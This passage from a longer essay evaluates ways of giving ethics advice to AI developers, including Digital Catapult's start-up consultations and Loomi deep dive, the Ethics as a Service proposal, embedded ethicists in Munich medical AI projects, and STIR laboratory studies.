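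The argument about openness is plausible because the start-ups had a lot to lose. By 2021 the programme offered each of them up to $100,000 in cloud computing credit, and a founder who thought the advisers could take this away would have had good reason not to mention worries about the product. But Digital Catapult had no comparison group of start-ups whose advisers did pass judgement, so it couldn't show that its own start-ups were more open. Its evidence is the advisers' impression that companies were willing to engage and took criticism well.

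The argument about yes-or-no questions is weaker. A reviewer can approve a product on a condition, such as that managers can't see who refused consent, without declaring the whole company ethical or unethical. The main drawback of giving no verdict is that a founder with a harmful product could hear the advice and ignore it.

By 2021 the programme required applicants to have assessed the ethical impacts of their product before entry, according to Digital Catapult's *Machine Intelligence Garage Impact Report 2021* (2021). It then offered advice without conditions. This is a sensible way to combine a requirement with advice, although a self-assessment is easy to pass.

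### The checklist that companies asked for

Start-ups often asked Digital Catapult for a checklist, and it refused. It said its framework was meant to prevent a checklist approach, because acting ethically means more than doing the minimum to get approval. It wanted to encourage a lasting way of thinking.

Refusing to provide a checklist is understandable but a little unfair to the start-ups that ask for one. Digital Catapult conceded that it is hard to know where to start. Some of these companies had fewer than five people, and the framework gave them dozens of questions in no order of importance. A founder who wants a checklist may be looking for an easy pass, or may just want to know what to do first.

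The companies' other feedback suggests that many were in the second position:

- **An owner for each issue.** Companies wanted to know how to divide up the responsibility. The person who can tell whether the data is biased is probably not the person who can tell whether the company hires fairly.
- **Priorities.** Some needed more help in deciding which issues to deal with first. Digital Catapult offered this in its "deep dive", a year-long version of the advice that only a few companies took.
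- **Drop-in sessions.** Participants suggested one-to-one clinics, because new issues arise after the first conversation.

Participants in the fairness checklist studies also didn't know who was responsible for an item, so adding an adviser had not solved the problem. Larger companies had the same problem. In 2020 Digital Catapult brought together a working group that included the BBC, the *Guardian*, Rolls-Royce and the chip designer Arm. Digital Catapult's *Challenges to Responsible AI Adoption in Industry* (2021) reports that members complained of unclear responsibilities and discussed a checklist among other tools.

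### Nobody counted the changes

The 2020 report describes what companies and advisers discussed, but not how many companies acted on the advice. It mentions that some start-ups had decided against projects in the interest of fairness, but it doesn't attribute those decisions to the consultations.

According to the 2021 impact report, start-ups in the programme had raised more than £52 million, 52 per cent of those surveyed had increased their turnover, and 67 per cent had taken on staff. The report's only figure about ethics is that 76 per cent called ethics a critical and consistent part of their decision-making.

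That 76 per cent is weak evidence. The companies were describing themselves to an organisation that had given them free computing, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Since the programme only took companies that had already assessed their ethical impacts, many might have said the same when they joined.

Better evidence would have been easy to collect. Digital Catapult had a record of each consultation, and most consultations ended with agreed steps, so someone could have phoned each company six months later and asked which steps it had taken. This wouldn't have shown what the companies would have done with the framework alone, but it would have shown whether they acted on the advice or only enjoyed it.

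### Ethics as a Service

Morley and colleagues made the Digital Catapult work part of a larger proposal, which they called Ethics as a Service after the way companies buy cloud computing. Floridi is a co-author, three other co-authors worked for Digital Catapult, and Jessica Morley, the lead author, received part of her funding from it. They therefore know the programme well but are not neutral about it.

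Companies can buy cloud computing in three forms. With *software as a service*, such as web-based email, the provider runs everything and the customer uses it. With *infrastructure as a service*, the customer rents machines and storage and controls almost everything on them. With *platform as a service*, the provider manages the operating system and storage, and the customer builds an application on top.

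Morley and colleagues match each form to a way of dividing up ethics work. The result is too strict if an outside body decides everything, and too flexible if the company does. Ethics as a Service corresponds to the platform, with an independent board providing what every project needs and the developers applying it to their own product.

| Task | Company decides everything | Ethics as a Service | Outside body decides everything |
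|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Board | Outside body |
| Define what each principle means for the product | Company | Company, by a process the board sets | Outside body |
| Choose translational tools | Company | Company, from a list the board approves | Outside body |
| Review the product before, during and after development | Company | Company | Outside body |
| Audit the result | Company | Board | Outside body |

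Under the proposal, the board would write the code with the people whom the company's systems might affect, and those people would have a real chance to change the design. The board would also set out how to shut down a system that breaches the code and how to repair the damage. Its audits would cover the company's overall behaviour as well as the finished product. Developers would have to publish how they followed the process, including who made each decision, when and why.

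The analogy helps show who does what, but it leaves out a difference in incentives. A cloud customer who builds a bad application soon finds out because it crashes, but a company that does its share of the ethics work badly may notice nothing, because the harm falls on someone else, such as the worker who didn't dare refuse. The audits and published reasons are therefore the most important parts of the proposal, because they give the company a reason to do its share properly.

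Those parts were missing at Digital Catapult. Morley and colleagues call its work a partial pilot, consisting of the framework, the consultations and the independent committee. The advisers didn't audit anyone. The start-ups mostly received conversation with their developers, which the proposal doesn't list among the board's duties. So the pilot tested the advice but not the controls that were supposed to prevent ethics washing.

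Having the same board advise and audit, as the full proposal would, might also be difficult. Digital Catapult believed that start-ups were frank because the advisers could not pass judgement.

Morley and colleagues raise a different worry, that a board auditing companies it has helped might exaggerate its own success. They leave open whether a separate group should do the audits. They also ask how to choose the board's members, whether paying them would create a conflict of interest, and who should be responsible for stopping a harmful system. They don't know how the model would vary between a start-up and a large company or between sectors. At Digital Catapult, the start-up kept the power to stop a product.

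Morley and colleagues encouraged others to run pilots and publish the results. Corrêa and colleagues took up the idea in Brazil. In their version, a company answers questionnaires on privacy, children's rights, discrimination and consumer rights. The answers produce a score for the system's impact on each ethical principle, and a higher score brings more demanding recommendations. A human ethics board then makes the decision, because the researchers don't think software should make it. The questionnaires exist and the platform is a simple demonstration, but the researchers left it to others to create the board.

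### What became of the programme

The consultations grew for a while. By May 2020 the programme had taken on more than 80 companies, and Digital Catapult (2020) appointed six more advisers to meet what it called significantly increased demand. The new advisers included a mathematician who studied ethics in mathematics and a philosopher from Oxford. In 2021 the work won an award for AI ethics at CogX, a technology festival, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Digital Catapult among the CogX Awards 2021 Winners* (2021). A research centre at the school had mentored six start-ups individually over the previous year.

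Then Digital Catapult changed its approach. In *Ethics upskilling and tool development for startups*, a case study on the UK government's website, it explains that consultations without longer support "only create limited change". Advisers spent most of the time finding out what the start-up did. They discussed and evaluated ethical issues but gave the companies no guidance on how to tackle them.

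This criticism deserves more weight than the earlier praise, because organisations seldom criticise their own award-winning services in public. But it is still an opinion unsupported by figures, and Digital Catapult gave it while explaining why people should prefer the replacement.

In the new Ethics Upskilling Programme, each workshop covers one area of ethics and gives start-ups a tool for it, which they then discuss with other founders in peer mentoring sessions. Start-ups begin with an "ethics MOT", named after Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars, which helps them choose priorities and draw up a plan. A questionnaire on data ethics generates a label showing how the company is doing. Digital Catapult once refused requests for a checklist because it didn't want companies chasing a stamp of approval, but this label is fairly close to such a stamp.

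The change addresses some of what companies had asked for, particularly on priorities. But Digital Catapult admits that success depends on participants being proactive and taking the tools seriously, which is the usual weakness of tools without an adviser. A founder who thinks GDPR covers everything can fill in the questionnaire on that basis, and will be corrected only if another founder happens to know better.

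A less drastic way to reduce the wasted time would have been for the advisers to read about each start-up before the meeting. The start-up could have written a description of its product, data and customers, perhaps with a documentation template. This would have left more of the meeting for questions like the one about refusing consent. The start-ups would still have lacked support afterwards, which only more of an adviser's time could provide.

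Machine Intelligence Garage ended in 2023, after 17 cohorts and more than 150 start-ups. Digital Catapult explains in a history of its AI work that cheaper computing had removed much of the programme's original purpose. *De-risking AI adoption and forging a vital support network for early-stage founders*, Digital Catapult's closing piece on the programme, praises the ethics support and again measures success by investment, turnover and jobs.

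Advice from people continued in a new form. Digital Catapult now helps to deliver BridgeAI, a government-funded programme that promotes AI in industries such as farming and construction. In March 2025 Digital Catapult was looking for volunteers to mentor start-ups in the programme on AI risks, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Responsible AI mentors* (2025). Ethics is one of several areas of experience listed in the notice, along with others such as privacy, security, regulatory compliance and technical risk.

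## Loomi: a year of ethics advice to one company

Digital Catapult gave a few start-ups more than a single consultation, through year-long "deep dives". The fullest account of a deep dive is about Loomi, a company of about ten people that made virtual assistants.

Loomi's software brought a user's email, calendar and news together, worked out what mattered to that person and showed it first. Its customers included media and financial services companies. An assistant like this reads private messages and decides what its user doesn't see, so few people will use it unless they trust it. Digital Catapult's *Unveiling the commercial value of the responsible use of AI* (2021) lists the need for trust as one of Loomi's reasons for taking part, along with a wish to do some good.

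### How a deep dive worked

By April 2020 Digital Catapult had completed two deep dives and had six more under way. Each began with intensive conversations between the company and two members of the ethics committee, which also ran the short consultations. The two advisers learned about the company beforehand and prepared questions specific to it, which should have saved some of the time that short consultations spent on background.

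In the first three months of a typical deep dive, the advisers and the start-up held several half-day workshops and drew up an "ethics roadmap", a staged list of recommendations. The advisers could also interview or survey employees, so they didn't have to rely on the founder's view of the company. From the third month to the tenth, they met the company once a quarter and helped it act on the recommendations. The last months were for conclusions, next steps and a case study.

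If Loomi's year followed this pattern, it may have involved only a few days of meetings, far less time than an embedded ethicist would spend with a team. But these advisers came back, so they could ask what the company had done since the last meeting, and the company knew they would ask.

Loomi postponed its launch to make room for the deep-dive programme and the work that came out of it, according to Digital Catapult's *Loomi*, a shorter case study. Al Ramich, Loomi's founder and chief executive, called the programme "a serious time commitment" and didn't think it was right for every start-up.

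### The roadmap

The adviser who led the deep dive wrote the roadmap in consultation with Loomi and fitted it to the company's existing plans for the product. The roadmap had five milestones.

| When | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Within a month | Write clear policies on user information before the test version goes live. Explain the product's terms and features, and have an outsider check the explanations. Train staff in data protection and in what to do if they come across something criminal or upsetting. |
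| Within the next quarter | Explore the consequences for different groups of people. Get useful feedback from test users. Document the datasets. |
| Before a soft launch or a change of business model | Hold a workshop with outsiders and social scientists. Plan for the failure of the business. Back up marketing claims with evidence. |
| Every six months | Review the ethics of the product alongside its security, and whenever the team plans a big change. |
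| Within a year | Consider working with academic researchers on benefits, risks and bias. |

A dated list like this addresses the complaint of other start-ups that they didn't know which of the framework's 79 questions to tackle first. It also contains advice that a general checklist would probably lack, such as planning for bankruptcy because somebody would still hold information taken from Loomi's customers' emails.

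The workshop before launch was meant to consider people who don't use the product. This group is important for an email assistant because the software reads messages from people who never agreed to it. Loomi had its users' consent to collect their information, but it could not realistically ask everyone who wrote to them.

Loomi didn't have to follow any of this advice. Digital Catapult describes its roadmaps as recommendations, since small teams may not have time for every item. It acknowledges that Loomi might still have been exploring some milestones when the case study was published, but doesn't identify them, so outsiders can't tell how much of the roadmap the company finished.

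### Tools that the advisers recommended

The advisers suggested two translational tools for the second milestone. One was consequence scanning, a group exercise from the British think tank Doteveryone. A team lists the intended and unintended consequences of a product or feature, then decides which good ones to focus on and which bad ones to reduce. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* recommends doing this when a team first conceives a product, when it plans its roadmap and when it creates each feature.

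Someone at Loomi might have pointed out that an assistant that hides unimportant email will sometimes hide a message sent by a user's sister. The team would write this down and assign a named person to deal with it, perhaps by letting users see what the software has hidden. Companies in the short consultations had wanted problems to have an owner in this way.

Doteveryone designed the exercise to need little preparation or expertise, so Loomi could have run it without an adviser. The advisers contributed by choosing it from the many tools available and saying when to use it. Ramich later singled out the exercise for its effect on the company's strategy and decisions.

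The advisers suggested documenting data with datasheets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) modelled these on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet has seven groups of questions, covering a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning or labelling, suitable uses, sharing and maintenance. The questions discourage yes-or-no answers; one is whether a sample represents the larger set it came from and how this was checked. Gebru and colleagues say they did not intend the questions as a checklist.

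Digital Catapult offered datasheets as one possible method but doesn't mention whether Loomi completed one. Loomi did examine its data, and changed the product as a result.

### Three changes to the product

**Explaining recommendations.** Loomi added a "why am I seeing this?" function to each key recommendation, which users can click to see the information that led the software to make it. This fits the first milestone, which was for the company to explain how its system worked and included examples of labels, such as "similar attributes", that would baffle an outsider. The roadmap didn't include this function, and as far as the record shows, Loomi designed it to meet the aim the advisers had set. The company also took on a separate project with Brunel University about explaining algorithms to non-experts, which may have influenced the design too.

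**Limiting stored email.** Loomi's system extracts the information it needs from an email and discards the full text. The company also encrypted information linked to individual users and restricted which staff could see which parts of the database. Someone who broke into the system would find no full emails, but the extracted information could still be sensitive, such as a note that a user has an appointment at a cancer clinic.

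It is harder to credit the advisers with this change. None of the roadmap's items concerns storing email, and Digital Catapult describes Loomi as continuing to make responsible decisions about data, which suggests it already was. GDPR also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, so a good lawyer might have recommended the same privacy features, although Digital Catapult presents them as going beyond GDPR.

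**Finding the bias in the Enron emails.** Loomi had trained its prototype on a collection of real emails from Enron, an American energy company, that became public during legal investigations. Companies rarely let outsiders read their email, so developers have few alternatives. When the advisers recommended a closer look at data sources, the Loomi team noticed how narrow this one was. The emails came from about 150 people, and their language was corporate, with a lot of finance jargon. Most of the messages came from an even smaller group, mainly senior executives and managers, according to *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025).

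An assistant that learned from these emails might handle a memo about a contract well but misjudge a message from a school about a sick child. Its mistakes would then fall more heavily on people who don't write like executives. The Loomi team concluded that it needed more data, especially informal, personal, non-commercial writing.

The advisers have their best claim to credit here, since the roadmap told Loomi to examine its data, and Loomi found a specific fault when it did. The team had expected some bias but had apparently not worked out what kind, and although it had already built a prototype, nobody looked until the advisers prompted them. The team could have found out without an adviser by reading a few hundred of the emails, or by answering the datasheet question about whether a sample is representative.

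Another datasheet question is whether the people in a dataset agreed to its use. Enron's employees never agreed to have their data used to train a virtual assistant. Digital Catapult doesn't say whether anyone at Loomi or any of the advisers discussed this.

### From 60–70 to 98 per cent accuracy

Digital Catapult reports that Loomi eventually raised its model's accuracy from 60–70 per cent to 98 per cent, which would cut errors from 300–400 per 1,000 items to 20. Digital Catapult offers this as an example of ethics and product quality going together.

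Accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a description of the test set, the examples that developers normally keep out of training to measure accuracy, and Digital Catapult doesn't describe one. If Loomi tested its software on more Enron emails, a high score would be weak evidence of how well it works on anyone else's. If it measured the early figure on a mixture of personal emails and the later one on business news, the improvement might come entirely from the easier test. This is plausible, since Digital Catapult mentions that accuracy was sometimes even higher in areas with a lot of public information.

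It is also unclear which tasks the software was getting right. Loomi was working on at least three: recognising that two names refer to the same person or company, sorting items into categories, and tagging them. A program can do one of these very well and another poorly.

Even if the figures are sound, the ethics advice may not explain them, because Loomi rebuilt its method in the meantime and that could easily improve accuracy by itself. Loomi began with a taxonomy, which sorts things into a hierarchy, so that an invoice is a kind of financial document. It moved to an ontology, which also records other relationships, such as that Priya works for the client who sent the invoice. A system with this information can connect an email from Priya to the unpaid invoice even if she doesn't mention it.

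Digital Catapult says Loomi rebuilt its method to earn users' trust. That may be true, but any company whose assistant was wrong a third of the time would have wanted to fix it. The advisers more plausibly deserve credit for any improvement that came from more varied data. Loomi could have measured that improvement by training the old and new methods separately on the old and new data, then testing all four versions on the same emails, but Digital Catapult reports no such comparison.

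### The 45 per cent conversion figure

Digital Catapult also reports that after Loomi began describing its product in plain English, it had "an increased 45% conversion rate" of website visitors into customers. This could mean that the rate rose by 45 per cent or to 45 per cent. If 2 in every 100 visitors had become customers before, the first reading gives about 3 in 100 and the second gives 45.

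The number of visitors is also missing. On the first reading, if the site had 1,000 visitors before the change and 1,000 after it, sign-ups would have risen from 20 to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Digital Catapult concedes that it is difficult to attribute the growth in customers to better communication alone. According to the Loomi team, though, the new way of communicating was the biggest change to the business in that period, and many other things stayed the same. This is a reasonable argument that the communication had some effect. But a company can also raise its conversion rate by hiding its product's faults, so the explanations themselves are better evidence of ethical improvement than the number of people who signed up after reading them.

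The roadmap recommended that Loomi support its marketing claims with evidence. Digital Catapult's claims about the deep dive would also have been stronger with more evidence.

### How much credit the advisers deserve

Digital Catapult was describing its own service and wanted other start-ups to apply for it. Loomi was also a very willing client that already cared about ethics, partly for commercial reasons, and Ramich gave the deep dive ten out of ten for both benefit and service. A company that joined reluctantly might not have used the roadmap.

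Some of the evidence is still better than a satisfied client's opinion. Loomi delayed its launch, which companies don't do lightly. During the delay, it relabelled features that users found unclear and looked for different ways to evaluate news sources. A friendly adviser seeking publicity would be unlikely to invent such modest changes. Together with the Enron finding, this evidence makes it plausible that the advice changed the product, although the commercial figures don't prove it.

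Some deep dives did not lead to changes that an outsider could check. Digital Catapult also advised Alchera Technologies, which uses sources such as CCTV footage to track the movement of vehicles and pedestrians. Alchera clarified that its ethical commitments mattered as much as its legal ones, which had implications for how it would work in countries with weaker data laws. That could be important, but Digital Catapult gives no example of a contract Alchera refused or a product it altered.

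The Loomi case doesn't show how much the advisers helped apart from the tools they recommended. Ramich praised consequence scanning, which any team can download, and a datasheet might have exposed the problem with the Enron emails. But someone at a ten-person company has to find these tools and make time for them while everyone is busy getting the product ready. The advisers found the tools for Loomi, which agreed to make time for them.

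As with the short consultations, the advisers could easily have followed up by marking each item on the roadmap as done, changed or dropped at their quarterly meetings. The dropped items would have been the most useful, because they would have shown what a willing company does with advice it finds inconvenient.

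## Medical AI projects: an ethicist who joins the team

In a typical Digital Catapult deep dive, the advisers came back about once a quarter, so the start-up made most of its decisions between their visits. An embedded ethicist is present for many more of those decisions. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have developed this approach for medical AI and used it in seven projects since 2019.

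### The proposal

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, propose that ethicists and developers deal with ethical issues together, from the first plans for a medical AI system until hospitals use it. (Universities also use the name "embedded ethics" for philosophy lessons in computer science courses.) McLennan and colleagues define an ethical issue as any point on which people are uncertain or disagree about what to do, or about what an ethical idea means for the technology, such as who will benefit from a device or whether it will replace human workers.

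They think medicine needs embedded ethicists because patients often cannot easily protect themselves and the existing safeguard comes late. Research ethics committees often first see a medical AI system when it is ready for clinical trials, after much of the development is done.

Medicine may also make the ethicist's job easier. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues that principles borrowed from medical ethics won't achieve much in AI, partly because AI developers lack the common aims and professional history that doctors share. McLennan and colleagues reply that this matters less when a team is building something for doctors, since an ethicist can bring the hospital's values into the project early.

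Ideally the ethicist is a full member of the team. McLennan and colleagues give the example of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a centre for biologically inspired engineering. She went to lab meetings, co-wrote papers and helped draft research protocols. If a project can't afford this, an ethicist who works elsewhere can regularly join its meetings, online if necessary. McLennan and colleagues rule out calling the ethicist only when the team sees a problem, which is how most hospital ethics services work.

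The ethicist has to state which ethical theory an argument relies on and why it suits the project. Suppose the team is building software that ranks patients for treatment. An ethicist who wants to save as many lives as possible may give different advice from one who puts the sickest first, and the engineers should know which principle the advice is based on.

McLennan and colleagues let each project choose who makes the final decision, as long as it chooses at the beginning. The ethicist could advise while somebody else decides, as in hospitals, or the project could share decisions more widely. Either way, they want a procedure for disagreements between ethicists and developers. They don't want embedded ethicists to govern the project, because, like Digital Catapult, they think this would make people less open. But they also expect that regulation or certification will sometimes be needed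 to enforce standards, since companies may ignore advice that costs them money.

An embedded ethicist needs training in ethical analysis, which could come from philosophy, medical ethics, sociology or anthropology. They also need a basic grasp of machine learning and the relevant branch of medicine. Few people have this combination, so McLennan and colleagues suggest internships and joint training programmes. They doubt that teaching ethics to engineers would be enough, because becoming good at ethical analysis takes years of study.

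### What the ethicist does from week to week

*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes nine methods from the seven Munich projects. The methods rest on a simple weekly routine in which the embedded researcher attends the team's regular meetings, works in the same building if possible, and talks to colleagues individually. The researcher learns the technical details this way and can ask about a choice before the team has moved on.

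At the start of a project, the ethicist does a *stakeholder analysis*, listing who takes part in the project, who will be affected by it and where their interests conflict. The ethicist also does a *literature review* to collect the ethical problems others have found with similar technology. Early on, the ethicist and the team have to agree on what the job is. Engineers in Munich often wanted their ethicist to judge whether the research itself was ethical, as an outside ethics board would. Willem and colleagues accept some of these requests but advise setting limits, so that the ethicist has time to study the technology.

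Most of the methods belong to the development stage. With *ethnographic methods*, the researcher shadows colleagues, takes notes on how they make decisions and later analyses the notes. In *peer-to-peer interviews*, the researcher asks colleagues about their careers, their daily work, the pressures on them and what they think the work is for. Colleagues may leave out what they assume the interviewer knows, or what they would rather not tell someone they work with.

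Two methods involve people outside the team. In *focus groups*, a moderator presents a scenario for participants to discuss, which helps people who have never used anything like the technology. *Interviews with affected groups and outside experts* go into more detail. For a project on eczema and psoriasis, the Munich researchers interviewed representatives of patient groups, scientists and drug company staff.

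A *bias analysis* checks whether the data represents the people doctors will use the system on, and what the data leaves out. In *workshops* lasting two hours to a full day, the researcher presents findings to the team and they work out what to do. The last method is *joint publication* of the ethical findings in papers that engineers and doctors will read.

Willem and colleagues warn that people without training in these methods will use them badly. That is probably true of the interviews and the ethnography, though many engineers could run a good bias analysis.

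### What changed in the projects

One Munich project develops technology, including brain implants, to treat depression, pain and loss of working memory. A researcher embedded in the project studied the relationship between the neuroscientists and their patients, and found gaps in people's understanding of what happens after a clinical trial of an implant ends, when a patient may still have a device in their head that needs maintenance. The researchers concluded that such trials need exit plans and worked out who should help to write them.

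Another team, made up of two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist, built software to help hospitals with moral dilemmas, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. Doctors can't enter an important fact about a patient if the program has no field for it, so the team looked for missing variables and made sure that the software included a patient's likely quality of life after treatment as well as any extra years of life. They preferred to list too many factors, because it is easier to delete a useless one later than to notice that one is missing.

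In a third project, researchers tested models that flag unusual chest X-rays, comparing performance by sex, race, age and combinations of these. The gap between men and women was larger among old patients than among young ones, which left old women at a particular disadvantage. Testing sex and age separately would have missed how poorly the models performed for old women. Willem and colleagues conclude that developers should test combinations of groups, but they don't report that anyone corrected these models.

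In the fourth example, a team building diagnostic software for skin diseases combined an adviser with tools. It held workshops around datasheets, which Loomi's advisers also recommended, and model cards, short documents that describe what a trained model is for and how well it works. The team discussed what the model was unsuitable for and what might distort its results. It used the discussion to write the limitations section of a paper and attached a model card to the paper, so other developers can see the model's weak points before they reuse it.

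These results are more specific than most ethics advisers can point to, but the embedded researchers are describing their own work, chose the examples themselves, and don't say how often a team turned down their advice. Some of the findings also didn't need an embedded ethicist. An engineer could have tested the X-ray models after reading a checklist item about combinations of groups, and a doctor might well have asked about quality of life. The implant project is the best argument for embedding, because the problem was found by somebody who spent time watching scientists and patients interact.

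### An earlier experiment in laboratories

Scientists had been hosting similar researchers for years before the Munich projects. Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, spent three years in a laboratory developing a method called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), which places a humanist or social scientist among scientists and engineers as they work. A US National Science Foundation project coordinated 30 such studies in 13 countries, according to the grant summary on Grantome, and the STIR community now reports more than 80 on its website.

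The method relies on a regular conversation about one upcoming decision. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes its four parts: the decision itself, the considerations that bear on it, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. The visitor asks questions and returns to the parts as needed.

Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, used the method with biologists at Delft University of Technology in 2008 and Arizona State University in 2009. Eight PhD students took part. He followed four of them for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the lab. The other four served as controls, and he interviewed them only at the beginning and end.

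One student had to choose whether to put a human or a mouse gene into a microbe. He had discussed the technical considerations with his supervisors but not whether using a human gene was morally acceptable. He told Schuurbiers he had chosen the mouse gene partly because the other option would "put a piece of human in a micro-organism". They then discussed whether that matters if a gene is just a sequence that a chemist can copy.

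The changes in practice were more mundane:

- A student found an error in his calculations while going back over his work. He gave part of the credit to Schuurbiers's questions and part to a presentation he was preparing.
- Another student saw a diagram of his research that Schuurbiers had drawn, realised how many lines of work he had taken on, and decided that he had to choose between them.
- Several members of one lab began wearing lab coats again. Schuurbiers had told a lab meeting that people wearing gloves to protect themselves from a harmful chemical were opening cupboards with the same gloves on. The argument that followed spread to lab coats, which hardly anybody wore.

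The lab coats illustrate what a person can add to a written rule. The lab already had safety regulations, and one researcher had a clean, ironed coat on a chair but worried that wearing it would seem odd to colleagues. After the meeting, the researcher saw a colleague in a lab coat and put one on too. Another copy of the regulations probably wouldn't have helped, because everyone knew the rule and nobody wanted to be the only one following it.

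Schuurbiers admits that the sample is small. He also doesn't report whether the four controls changed their habits, so the study can't show how much of the change would have happened without him. He observed no change in practice from the discussions about genes and the purpose of research, though the students said they found them worthwhile.

### Keeping a distance from the team

He also found that the students became interested in the broader questions only once his visits were helping them with their own research. Such help is one way to earn epistemic trust, which *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) treats as central to getting ethics into engineering work. But an ethicist who depends on being useful and welcome has a reason to avoid saying unwelcome things. Schuurbiers says he was a guest in the lab and couldn't let criticism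 spoil good relationships.

Bleher and Braun worry that an ethicist who joins the team may drift towards its outlook, or may use the position to steer the team's discussion towards the ethicist's own views. The approach relies so heavily on one person's judgement that it has little protection against either.

STIR partly addresses the second danger by requiring the visitor to ask questions without introducing values or suggestions of their own. But a visitor who sees something seriously wrong can then only hope that the scientist will notice it too. Schuurbiers relaxed the rule and raised ethical topics himself, and the Munich ethicists make recommendations. It would be strange to forbid a team's ethicist to give an opinion on medical software that could harm patients.

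McLennan and colleagues rely on openness instead. They want ethicists to explain their reasoning, and projects to report the main ethical issues, disagreements and unresolved questions as far as confidentiality allows. In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) would also prefer the ethicist's funding to come from a grant or a central body. If a company does pay, they want a contract that lets the ethicist work independently, for example by publishing their findings.

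These measures would help with financial pressure, but an ethicist who has shared an office with the engineers for two years may go easy on them even without it. Yaddanapudi and colleagues describe a practice that seems better suited to this problem, in which STIR researchers regularly discuss their notes and choices with mentors and other researchers from outside the laboratory. An embedded ethicist could do the same with an ethicist who has never met the team and is willing to annoy it. In a company, that person would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which is a small obstacle.

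### Patients and users who are not there

An ethicist at a team meeting may speak up for patients without having consulted any. Moerenhout and colleagues object that embedded ethics focuses mainly on the relationship between ethicists and developers. The Munich toolbox includes optional methods for involving other people.

They explain why this matters with an invented case. Helena is 81, has diabetes and lives alone. After she falls, her children want to put a camera in her living room, a smart pill box in her kitchen and a smartwatch on her wrist. She refuses but won't explain why. She is in a relationship with a neighbour her children would disapprove of, sometimes skips her morning medicine when she feels unwell, and enjoys the visits that the gadgets would replace. Her children tell her to accept the monitoring or move into a care home.

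A good ethicist would raise concerns about Helena's privacy without meeting her, but might not guess that she fears losing the visits. The customers for such products may well be the users' worried sons and daughters, so a team that listens only to customers will hear a lot about safety but perhaps little about fears like Helena's.

Moerenhout and colleagues propose a four-step process. First, the ethicists and designers agree on terms for working together. Second, the ethicists review the literature and consult a small group that includes older people and carers, then write up the main conflicts as short cases like Helena's. Third, they take the cases to a larger group, including people who wouldn't use the technology or who oppose it, and look for solutions. For a camera, the solution might be a different kind of sensor or limits on who can see the pictures. Fourth, the designers build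 the solutions into a prototype, and the ethicists help when cost forces a choice between them.

The process still needs an ethicist, because people's preferences don't settle what is right. Helena's children sincerely want the camera, but someone has to argue whether their worry outweighs her wish to be left alone. A survey that counted three family members' votes would get this wrong.

The Munich researchers did involve outsiders. In the robot project, nursing students suggested uses that the engineers hadn't thought of. Later, nurses and engineers built a model care robot together out of Lego, then agreed on principles for the project, such as involving users and considering ethics early. But the robots are meant for older people, and Willem and colleagues' examples from this project feature nurses. Nurses know a great deal about older people, but as employees they may disagree with them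 about a machine that takes over some of their own work.

Moerenhout and colleagues have not yet tried their process on a real product. They acknowledge that designers could ignore the results and still advertise that ethicists and older people had taken part, and that nobody has a good way to measure whether their involvement was meaningful. But their proposal requires more than the Munich one on the point that matters most here, because a team can't complete it without talking to the people concerned.

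### The cost of a full-time ethicist

Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, depending on its scope. They call the expense a significant limitation, especially in poorer countries. A research consortium with dozens of scientists can probably find the money if its funder agrees. At a company the size of Loomi, hiring one more person would have increased the staff by about a tenth.

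They advise smaller projects to embed an ethicist only for selected phases and to limit the topics the ethicist covers. If a team can afford only one phase, planning seems the best choice, although the ethicist will then be gone if an engineer later changes the plan.

STIR projects suggest that even a small amount of time can be useful. Schuurbiers spent roughly 100 to 140 hours in each lab. Yaddanapudi and colleagues spent even less, holding weekly conversations over 12 weeks with early-career scientists on a German COVID-19 project. With some scientists, all the conversations after a first visit were online. One scientist at first saw public engagement as time lost from the lab but ended up planning an exhibit for an open day. Another started to redistribute project money within their research group. But one of the five participants dropped out for lack of time, and the study had no controls.

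Other researchers have adapted the STIR conversations so that scientists and engineers can hold them without a social scientist. The conversations then cost almost nothing, but they are again a tool that depends on the team's own sense of what is worth discussing.

### Ethics teams in two American consortia

Funding ethics work doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to the ethicists. Researchers interviewed 17 people from two large, federally funded consortia in the United States that develop AI for medicine. The funders had required both to include ethics work, as many ethicists ask.

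The funders also tied continued payments to collecting data on schedule, but put no similar pressure on the ethics work. Money for the ethics teams often arrived late. One team planned a community council to advise on data collection but had no budget for it for a year, and data collection started without the council. In some cases the funder disliked a project's ethics proposal and replaced its ethics team with one from a rejected application. The new ethicists then had to work from a plan they hadn't written, with colleagues who hadn't chosen them.

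Ethicists and computer scientists also disagreed about what the job was. Some data scientists thought they were already doing ethics when they corrected a biased algorithm. Ethicists wanted to discuss how the project had obtained the data and whom the software might harm later. One ethics team held office hours, and almost nobody brought an ethical question.

The interviews come from only two consortia, and nearly half of the interviewees were ethicists, who may be inclined to blame others. But their complaints are specific, and several concern budgets and dates that others could check. McLennan and colleagues had warned against most of these arrangements in 2022. The ethicists were on the projects' organisation charts, but many of them didn't take part in decisions from the start, as embedded ethicists would.

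Interviewees did better where the project head insisted that people listen to the ethicists. This arrangement is fragile because it ends when that person leaves. A funder could strengthen it by releasing money for data collection only after the ethics team has begun work.

### Whether this would work in companies

McLennan and colleagues expect embedded ethics to be easiest to introduce in universities and in partnerships between public bodies and companies. They think companies might pay for it too, because a harmful product costs them money. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from publicly funded research.

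The method can probably transfer to companies. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, used the STIR approach with researchers in biotechnology companies, so some firms will let an outsider in to ask questions. The American consortia also faced pressure to meet targets, since their data milestones had much the same effect as a launch date.

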